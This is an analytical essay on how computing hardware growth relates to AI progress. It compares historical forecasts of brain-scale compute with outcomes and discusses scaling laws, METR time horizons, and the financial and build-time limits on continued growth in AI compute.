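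The H100 chip of 2022 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is in the middle of the range of estimates for the brain. If chips double in speed every two years, they passed the low end of the range, 10^13, in about 2009 and will reach the high end, 10^17, in about 2035. So although the two ends differ by a factor of 10,000, any estimate between them implies that a single chip matches the brain's speed in the early twenty-first century.

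The right doubling time depends on the question. For a fixed budget, the relevant measure is computing power per dollar, which doubled every 1.5 to 2.3 years according to several older studies listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*. The world's total AI chip capacity has recently doubled every seven months, mostly because buyers are spending more. That rate is the one to use for estimating how soon the world could run a large number of brain-scale systems, as long as spending keeps rising.

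The argument gets weaker when estimates of the brain's computing power span a wide range. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives estimates from 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a span of 38 doublings, or 76 years at two years per doubling. Anyone who takes the top of that range seriously cannot conclude much about the early decades of this century.

### How the forecasts turned out

Researchers have made hardware forecasts of this kind since 1950, and enough of the dates have passed to check them.

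| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing: 10^9 bits of storage | 1950 | about 2000 | before 1990 on supercomputers |
| Moravec: 10^13 operations/s for $10,000 | mid-1980s | 2020 or 2030 | by 2020, with speed to spare |
| Bostrom: 10^14 on the top supercomputer | 1998 | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom: 10^17 on the top supercomputer | 1998 | 2015–2024 | by 2020 |
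| Moravec: 10^14 in a home computer | 1998 | before 2030 | about 2025 |
| Hutter: one computer matches a brain | 2012 | 2032–2042 | 2022, if 10^15 is enough |

Turing's forecast of 10^9 bits within 50 years required memory to double only about every four years, since growing from the Manchester machine's 165,000 bits takes 12.6 doublings. According to Moravec, supercomputers already had eight times Turing's figure in 1990. By 2000, 10^9 bits of disk space cost little more than a dollar.

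Turing also expected that by then a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program came close in 2000, and none reached that standard until the large language models of the 2020s.

Bostrom's dates for supercomputers held up well. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and Japan's Fugaku did about 4 × 10^17 in 2020. The slowdown in individual processors hardly mattered, because supercomputers used more of them. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) estimated the brain's computing power at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and reported a belief that a single computer would match it in 20 to 30 years. An H100 reached the lower figure in ten years, at least for 16-bit numbers.

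Moravec's forecasts look less steady when compared over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years, but nobody funded one. He later raised the estimate to 10^13 and then to 10^14, the last time because he switched from comparing numbers of neurons to comparing volumes. That hundredfold increase alone delays the forecast by 13 years if computing power doubles every two years.

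Moravec's 1998 forecast was for a machine costing about $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card does about 10^14 FLOP/s. It had a list price of $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, and sold for about $2,500 at the end of 2025 (Beschizza, 2025, *Get ready for the $5090 5090*). Allowing for the price of the rest of the computer, Moravec was roughly right about speed.

Moravec was wrong about memory. He had noticed that computers always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and he expected this to continue. Bostrom relied on the same ratio when he concluded that speed would be the bottleneck. But an H100 has one byte for every 12,000 operations per second. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less than the 100 terabytes Moravec thought a human-like machine would need.

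### Present machines and the brain

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 20 million H100s. The table shows how many brains they could match in speed if they ran at their peak.

| FLOP/s needed per brain | H100s per brain | Brains that 20 million H100s could match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 2 billion |
| 10^15 | 1 | 20 million |
| 10^17 | 100 | 200,000 |
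| 10^19 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 20 |

If each brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the world is less than two and a half doublings away from having enough chips for a million brains. At the recent pace, that would take 16 months.

If a machine had to keep 4.7 bits for every synapse in fast memory, storing one brain would take more than 700 H100s, and the same 20 million H100s could hold only about 27,000 brains. Memory has already limited brain simulations. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses of a simulated brain, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

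The comparison of energy efficiency also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 uses 35 times as much power for the same work. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain would be 3,500 times as efficient as the chip, and at 10^13 the chip would already be more efficient than the brain.

Price matters more in practice. In 1998, Moravec pointed out that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that hardware capable of 10^15 FLOP/s costs about $15,000, which is less than many workers earn in a year. Across Carlsmith's range, the cost runs from $150 to $1.5 million.

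Machines have also become more capable. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. It has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November 2026 it contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But it does not yet match people at everything. That same month, Epoch AI reported results for six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

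The timing of these abilities roughly fits the hardware argument. This is only modest evidence for it, because a breakthrough in 2010 or 2035 would have fitted the 10,000-fold range nearly as well.

### How much of the brain's detail matters

Most of the disagreement about speed comes from different views on how much biology a machine has to reproduce. In 2005 the Blue Brain project set out to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail on a computer that ran at about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 200 times his own upper estimate. Neuroscientists' estimates depend strongly on whether they start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, or start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can be left out.

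Better data might not settle the matter soon. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything. They found interesting structure but could not work out how the chip processes information.

The real requirement may be on the low side, because neurons are noisy and many of them do nearly the same thing. Evolution also had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts and could never redesign it from scratch. Carlsmith finds these arguments for a lower requirement more convincing than those for a higher one, though he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned the same way.

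Existing AI allows a more direct test of the very high estimates. If today's models needed 10^21 FLOP/s per copy, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run only 20 copies at once. More than a billion people use AI, so each copy must run on far less. The very high estimates may still be right for a faithful copy of a brain, but they are clearly too high for writing software or proving theorems.

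### Hardware without software

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the clearest case of having enough hardware without knowing how to use it. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, a million FLOP/s per neuron, the whole worm would need only 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, far less than a phone provides. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

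In the 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's doctoral adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that researchers had never had the chance to test this. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at about a million instructions per second, because the machines that researchers could afford got cheaper rather than faster. From 1990 the power available to researchers doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

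Turing also thought that the hardware would be the easy part, and called the problem "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate 60 people would produce about 10^9 digits in 50 years. He wanted a faster way and suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it.

Bostrom and Moravec gave biological reasons why this should work. The human genome has a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so learning must supply most of the brain's structure. The outer layer of the brain is also flexible. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. So a few general learning rules might be enough.

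Bostrom guessed in 1998 that neuroscientists would understand these rules well enough by about 2012. That did not happen, and by 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Developers built today's AI differently, using artificial neural networks that only loosely resemble the brain. Training a network on huge amounts of data produces a program that nobody would know how to write by hand. Computing power can therefore produce software as well as run it, which makes the hardware argument stronger than McCarthy's objection suggests. But it also means that the computing power needed to run a brain-scale system is the wrong threshold.

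### Training takes much more than running

In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. A machine fast enough to run a human-level system could therefore be far too slow to train one. This helps explain why so little happened when Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate in 2005.

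Moravec saw that a robot's training, unlike a person's education, can be copied, so large computers at a factory could do the learning once and send the result to many small machines. He thought the factory computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, which was far too low. Even at peak speed, a thousand H100s would need 16 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that went into training Grok 4.

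The brain also gives a rough idea of how much computation might be enough for training. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain uses about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. GPT-3's training took about a third of that, and Grok 4's took 500 times as much. Grok 4's training also exceeded the 10^26 FLOP that a brain would use in 30 years at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

If machines learned as efficiently as people, computing power for training would no longer be an obstacle, but they evidently do not. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model reads. Some of that efficiency comes from evolution, which shaped the brain a child starts with, and nobody has a good estimate of how much computing it would take to replace evolution's contribution.

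A higher threshold delays the date but does not change the form of the argument. If human-level ability in every field required a thousand times as much training compute as Grok 4, compute would have to double ten more times. That would take a little over four years at the recent pace of one doubling every 5.2 months, or 20 years at one doubling every two years.

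## What each doubling adds to a machine's abilities

Human-level ability is only one threshold, and doubling a machine's memory or speed lets it do somewhat more both below and above it. How much more depends on how quickly the memory or computation a task needs grows with the task's size. The same relation determines what people lose when growth slows.

For some tasks, doubling a machine's speed adds very little. A program that cracks a random password by trying every possibility has twice as much work to do for each extra bit, so a machine twice as fast can crack a password only one bit longer in the same time. In general, if a task of size n takes 2^n operations, a machine that can do R operations can handle sizes up to log₂ R. Making the machine a million times as fast adds only about 20 bits. If speed doubles every two years, n rises by one every two years, so exponential growth in speed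 produces only linear growth in the size of task the machine can complete.

Other tasks benefit much more from each doubling. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² one-digit multiplications, so a machine twice as fast can multiply numbers 41% longer in the same time. If speed doubles every two years, the length of the numbers doubles every four.

### A table of every possible conversation

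Extra memory helps a machine as little as extra computing power helps it guess passwords, if the machine uses that memory to store an answer to everything. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test this way. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly.

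When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match the exchange so far, and picks again. Block thought this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since every clever remark came from the programmers. He concluded that being able to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence, because how a machine produces its replies also matters.

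The list would contain about 10^1500 conversations by Block's estimate. He started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, assumed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour-long conversation. The length wasn't a problem for him, because his argument about the meaning of "intelligence" requires only that the machine be logically possible.

A lookup table with an n-bit input needs 2^n entries. The observable universe can hold about 10^120 bits, according to an estimate based on its surface area. Even if each entry took only one bit, a table of that size would cover inputs of about 399 bits (log₂ 10^120 ≈ 399), or some 50 characters of plain text at the common eight bits per character.

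The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, made a more generous calculation. Most strings of letters are nonsense, and a table can leave them out. English carries about one bit of information per character, so 399 bits cover about 400 characters, or 80 words. At 200 words a minute, that is 24 seconds of conversation. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the table would cover only about four minutes.

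In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated the longest conversation a memorizing machine could sustain with each of several kinds of storage. The last row applies his method to a single AI chip.

| Storage | Longest conversation |
| --- | --- |
| The whole universe, at one bit per smallest meaningful volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, in a universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
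| The same density, but only memory that light can reach in time | 27 seconds |
| As above, with the stricter limit based on surface area | 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
| One H100 chip | 2.4 seconds |

The third row is lower because no signal travels faster than light. In a 27-second conversation, a machine cannot use memory more than 27 light-seconds away, which rules out most of the universe. The mile-radius sphere holds nearly 30 quadrillion times as many bits as the chip but lasts about three seconds longer, because each doubling adds one character.

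A judge can hold only a few conversations, and a machine could store replies to those few in little memory. Shieber addressed this by treating the test as random sampling. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does well in more than 75 out of 100 randomly chosen ones is at most about 1 in 500, and for 750 out of 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. A judge who sees such results can be practically certain that the machine can handle conversations in general. No table that fits in the universe could do that, so the machine must be doing something other than looking up answers.

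Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible, so Block's point about definitions still holds. But nobody could build the machine, however long memory kept doubling. A program makes memory useful by working out answers from a small amount of stored data. A table of products for all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need 10^40 entries. Long multiplication needs only a 100-entry times table and about 400 steps.

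### Why theorists assume unlimited memory

Every real memory is finite, yet theorists usually analyse computers as if memory could grow without limit. Their standard model is the Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

A machine with N bits of memory has only 2^N possible states. If it runs without new input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. In principle, a table with 2^N rows, each giving the next state, describes the machine completely. For the memory of an H100, the table would have 2^(640 billion) rows, and nobody could learn anything from it. The program running on the chip may fit on a few pages, and it would work just as well with twice the memory. By assuming unlimited memory, theorists can study the program without considering the machine's size.

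Block considered a similar objection to his own example, that people with unlimited memory and lifespans could presumably keep conversing for ever, while his machine would run out of lines after an hour. He agreed, and replied that nobody can describe such idealised people without saying something about how the mind works inside, which was what he had wanted to show. The two ways of multiplying differ in the same way. With extra memory, the school method can handle longer numbers straight away, but a table can't until somebody adds the new entries.

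Assuming that a real machine has unlimited memory is sound for any task it finishes without running out, because up to that point the finite and unlimited machines behave identically. The assumption fails for tasks that need more memory than anyone can supply, such as Block's.

Some theorems also hold only for machines with unlimited memory. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. For a machine with N bits of memory and no input, this can be decided by running it for 2^N steps. If it hasn't stopped by then, it has repeated a state and never will. But with only 400 bits, that means more than 10^120 steps, so Turing's theorem is the better practical guide, even though it is strictly about a machine that cannot exist.

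Theory can also mislead about small tasks. A program that takes 2^n steps is faster than one that takes 1,000 × n² steps for every n up to 18, although it is far slower for large n. Block made a related point about the claim by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that intelligence has to avert an exponential explosion of search. Averting the explosion could mean avoiding it altogether or just postponing it for long enough, and Block thought human brains might only postpone it. If so, a system whose search grows exponentially can still be intelligent, provided that its tasks stay short.

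### How error falls with training compute

For AI systems that learn, nobody can derive the cost of an ability from theory, so researchers measure it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and recorded how badly each one predicted the next word of a text. The error followed a power law:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute. Each doubling of compute lowers the error by about 3.4%. Halving it takes 20 doublings, or a million times as much compute.

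The error cannot follow the power law all the way down to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for the error with a fixed minimum and two terms that shrink, one as the model gets larger and the other as it is trained on more text. Adding compute therefore reduces the error less if the text runs out. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated that the largest models of 2028 could use about 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion. Repeating text about five times works nearly as well as using new text, but further repeats help less.

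Average error is a poor guide to what a model can do, so a 3.4% improvement can matter more than it sounds. One commenter on Nesov's essay pointed out that text covers an enormous number of rare subjects. A model that has mastered the common ones goes on to learn those that come up once in a hundred billion tokens, then rarer ones still. Learning any one of these subjects hardly changes the average error, but it matters a great deal to anyone who asks about that subject.

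Small improvements also add up in long tasks, because halving a model's error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete with the same chance of success. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, independently each time, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. At 0.5%, that rises to 138 steps.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR first times people on each task. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour.

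METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), measured a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, they would reach one month of human working time in about 2029.

Growth has been much faster since then. METR's newest results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. At the old rate, models would not have reached a working week until mid-2028.

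The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

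Long tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took people eight hours or more. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need to complete them.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This cannot explain the recent acceleration, because o1 was already past that range.

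The trend also applies mainly to work that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has yet measured how quickly such abilities improve with compute.

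### What a doubling of compute does to the horizon

Compute and software both improved while horizons grew, so the trend alone cannot show how much each contributed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models were trained by the same methods but with different amounts of compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from the models' results on other tests.

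Over about four orders of magnitude, the horizon rose roughly as compute to the power of 0.454. Doubling training compute therefore lengthens the horizon by 37%, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. The table compares this with the earlier examples.

| What improves | With twice the resources | With 1,000 times the resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input that a stored table can cover | 1 bit longer | 10 bits longer |
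| Numbers multiplied by the school method | 41% longer | 32 times as long |
| Language model's prediction error | 3.4% lower | 29% lower |
| Time horizon, with the same software | 37% longer | 23 times as long |

The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, partly because the Llama models were all trained on the same amount of text, regardless of size. After a correction for this, a single power law explained 95% of the variation within the model families, but some flattening remained.

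### Why breakthroughs may come while computing grows fast

Suppose that some important ability needs a certain amount of training compute, and nobody knows how much. It could be anywhere from today's level to a trillion times as much, a range of 12 orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude is equally likely. The chance that developers reach the required amount in a given year is then the share of the range that they cross in that year:

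chance per year = log₁₀(yearly growth factor) ÷ 12

If compute grows fivefold a year, it covers about 6% of the range each year, compared with about 1% if it grows 1.4-fold. Six years of the faster growth would cover 35% of the range, and the remaining 65% would take 53 years at the slower rate.

Even in this example, the breakthrough probably doesn't come during the fast period. The argument is only that it is more likely to come in any given year of fast growth than in any given year afterwards. The ratio between the two rates is a little under five, whatever the width of the range. With six orders of magnitude instead of 12, both percentages double.

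Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularised this argument in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that more compute and better algorithms were each multiplying the effective computing power behind AI by about three every year. Much of this growth came from one-time gains, such as developers raising their budgets from millions of dollars to many billions. He summed up the wider argument as "this decade or bust" and thought human-level AI was plausible by 2027.

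A year later Nesov calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year and could rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. By then one system would cost about $140 billion. If spending then stopped rising, growth would come only from each dollar buying more computing power, at about 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years. One commenter expected growth of 1.56-fold a year instead, because chip factories would keep expanding. At that rate the increase would take about 17 years.

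The assumption of equal likelihood only expresses ignorance. Estimates of the brain's speed span many orders of magnitude, so it is reasonable to spread the probability evenly over a wide range, but someone with good evidence that the threshold is close should be much more confident that machines will reach it during the fast period. The argument also assumes that machines lack only enough compute. If they instead lack an idea that people would find just as soon on any hardware, the speed of growth makes no difference. Moravec's account of AI before 1990 counts against the view that hardware doesn't affect how soon people find ideas, since researchers then could not afford the machines to find out which ideas worked.

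Nesov also worried about developers' new reliance on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. He cited a study in which this mostly brought out abilities that the model already had. The original model overtook the retrained one when both got enough attempts at each problem, somewhere between 8 and 400. The rapid growth of time horizons since then suggests that the method has kept improving models, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

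### What slower growth would delay

Whitfill and colleagues built the most explicit model of a slowdown. They treat the time horizon Y as a function of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A:

Y ∝ (A × C)^0.454

Software improves through experiments, which also need compute. If E is the compute that goes into experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

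The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find. A constant research effort therefore produces ever smaller percentage gains, and steady exponential progress requires growing effort. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

If C and E grow at the same rate, everything on the right-hand side is proportional to that rate, and so is the growth rate of the horizon. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

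To turn this into dates, the researchers used OpenAI's forecast of its spending on computing up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that spending keeps growing at the slower rate afterwards and that value for money keeps improving as before. The table shows the delays compared with extending the old trend.

| Milestone | Returns to compute | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-week tasks, half the time | constant | 2 years |
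| One-week tasks, half the time | falling | 7 years |
| One-month tasks, half the time | constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% of the time | constant | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to come after growth has slowed. The second row allows for the flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models.

AI models reached one-week tasks in 2026, about two years ahead of the old trend, whereas the projection with a slowdown had put them around 2030. The proportional relation is also in doubt. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the exponent is 0.454, software efficiency would have to rise 32-fold a year for the horizon to grow tenfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues had estimated a 3.5-fold yearly rise, although their 95% confidence interval ran from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

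More likely, the exponent has changed. The researchers measured it on models from before the boom in reinforcement learning, which Newsroom America credits with the gains in coding and mathematics. Their figures also left out the computing a model does while working on a task, and models since o1 have used much more of it.

Slower growth would still cause delays, but the starting point would be higher. Suppose the horizon is now one working week and grows tenfold a year. It would then reach a working month in about 7 months and a working year in about 20. If a slowdown in compute halved the growth rate, those times would double to about 15 and 41 months.

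### Progress without new chips

Better software needs no new chips, so a hardware slowdown would have a much smaller effect if efficiency kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless. The table applies the 12-orders-of-magnitude calculation to effective compute and shows the share of that range developers would cross each year.

| Software efficiency | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 1.4× a year |
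| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not improve | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Improves 3.5× a year regardless of compute | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Improves 3.5× a year now, but slows in step with compute | 10.4% | 2.2% |

The chance of a breakthrough falls by less than half in the middle row and by almost four fifths in the last row, just as it does without any software progress.

Software progress probably depends partly on compute, because developers find improvements by trying them out, and most of their research compute goes into such experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that final training runs use only about a tenth of it. Epoch AI therefore expects slower growth in compute to make new algorithms harder to find. It also noted in 2025 that companies could keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two by moving chips from experiments to training. During that time, research could begin to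 slow while training compute kept growing at the same rate.

Researchers matter as well as chips. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version of their model in which human labour has about twice the weight of compute in producing new ideas. Compute still drove most of the growth, because OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its computing power. In this version, halving the growth rate of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

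That result assumes that people do the research. Ord describes models in which AI systems do it instead, so the amount of labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and progress could speed up even if the hardware stayed the same. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility. In its original study, METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and they have now reached that length.

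Existing data are not enough to show how much progress would continue if hardware stopped growing, because compute, staff and software efficiency all rose together. In the equation for software progress, efficiency keeps improving when E is constant, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of software progress would halve after two or three years. The same commenter expected a sharp slowdown in compute growth by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the chips they already have.

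## How long money, power and chip factories can sustain the growth

About three quarters of the recent growth in AI computing has come from higher spending, so money may be the first thing to run short. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI. The US economy produces about $32 trillion a year. If OpenAI kept tripling its spending, it would reach that sum in

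log₃(32,000 ÷ 50) ≈ 5.9 years

and pass the output of the whole world about a year later. Anthropic would get there sooner. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate it would match the US economy in less than five years.

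Growth at these rates has to end by the early 2030s unless the economy starts growing faster than it ever has. Several other things could end it earlier.

### Cash and credit

Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Most of it comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, which until recently could pay for it with cash from their other businesses. Since 2023 their investment has grown by 70% a year, but their operating cash flow, the money a business brings in before it invests, has grown by only 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that on these trends their combined investment would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's investment already exceeded its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that the cash Amazon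 had left after investment fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion within a year.

All five companies are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years. But they can no longer raise their investment much faster than income without outside money. They are turning to loans, new shares and leases (FactSet, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic to examine how much lenders will provide. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with similar support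 from Google.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, but the interest rates are a reason for some caution. Lenders accepted 5.75% on the largest part of the loan that Broadcom supports but wanted 8.5% on the part it does not support, which is also repaid last. The guarantors earn much of their money from the AI boom. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Anthropic might need their help just when their own income was falling.

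The Information reports the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It combines an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data centres can cost $50 billion with a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030 to get a total of nearly $7 trillion. The forecasts collected in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* make that total more plausible, since analysts expect the hyperscalers alone to spend $5.4 trillion from 2026 to 2030.

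Eventually customers have to pay for this investment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate of more than $40 billion. Anthropic's passed $47 billion in May 2026. In mid-2026 their combined revenue was roughly a tenth of the industry's investment. Their revenue is growing faster than investment, so the gap could close within a few years, but only if they sustain growth rates that hardly any company of their size has ever had.

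### Time to build

Even a company with unlimited money has to wait for what it orders. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how this wait grows with a developer's total investment in computing.

| Investment | What the developer needs | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| under $30 million | rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | its own chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | a data centre | 1–2 years |
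| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | an upgraded chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build a system. Investors don't know what a much larger system will earn. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024. Investors would rather fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next, so longer build times delay each decision. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was growing 2.2-fold a year in 2025. At that rate, it would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI moved that date to about 2035 to account for the growing delays.

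The slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI's spending was set to grow faster in 2026 than in the year before the forecast, and investors have been paying for several steps at once. Companies have also found ways to build faster. xAI finished the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and different developers are building Anthropic's five new sites at the same time. Epoch AI acknowledged that the delay per tenfold increase might be as short as four months.

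The last row is harder to get around, because no developer has yet needed so many chips that someone had to build a new factory to make them. If the argument is right, its effects should appear as the largest companies approach $300 billion, which would be around 2028 at OpenAI's present pace.

### Longer training runs

Developers can also increase training compute without new chips by training for longer. Since 2020, the training runs of the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI. They will probably stop getting longer soon, though not because of shortages.

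Suppose a developer wants a model by a certain date and can choose when to start training it. An early start gives more training time, but a late start gives better chips for the same money and better training methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that starts d years before the deadline achieves effective compute proportional to

d × e^(−gd)

This is largest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that software improves threefold a year and computing power per dollar 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, so the best length for a training run is about 0.7 years, or 8.6 months. A developer that plans to train for longer would do better to start later.

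On the present trend, training runs will reach their best length around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute now grows fivefold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth will drop to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stop lengthening, and the doubling time will rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Runs would reach the limit sooner if software improved faster. At tenfold a year, the best run would last less than five months, and developers would have to shorten their runs.

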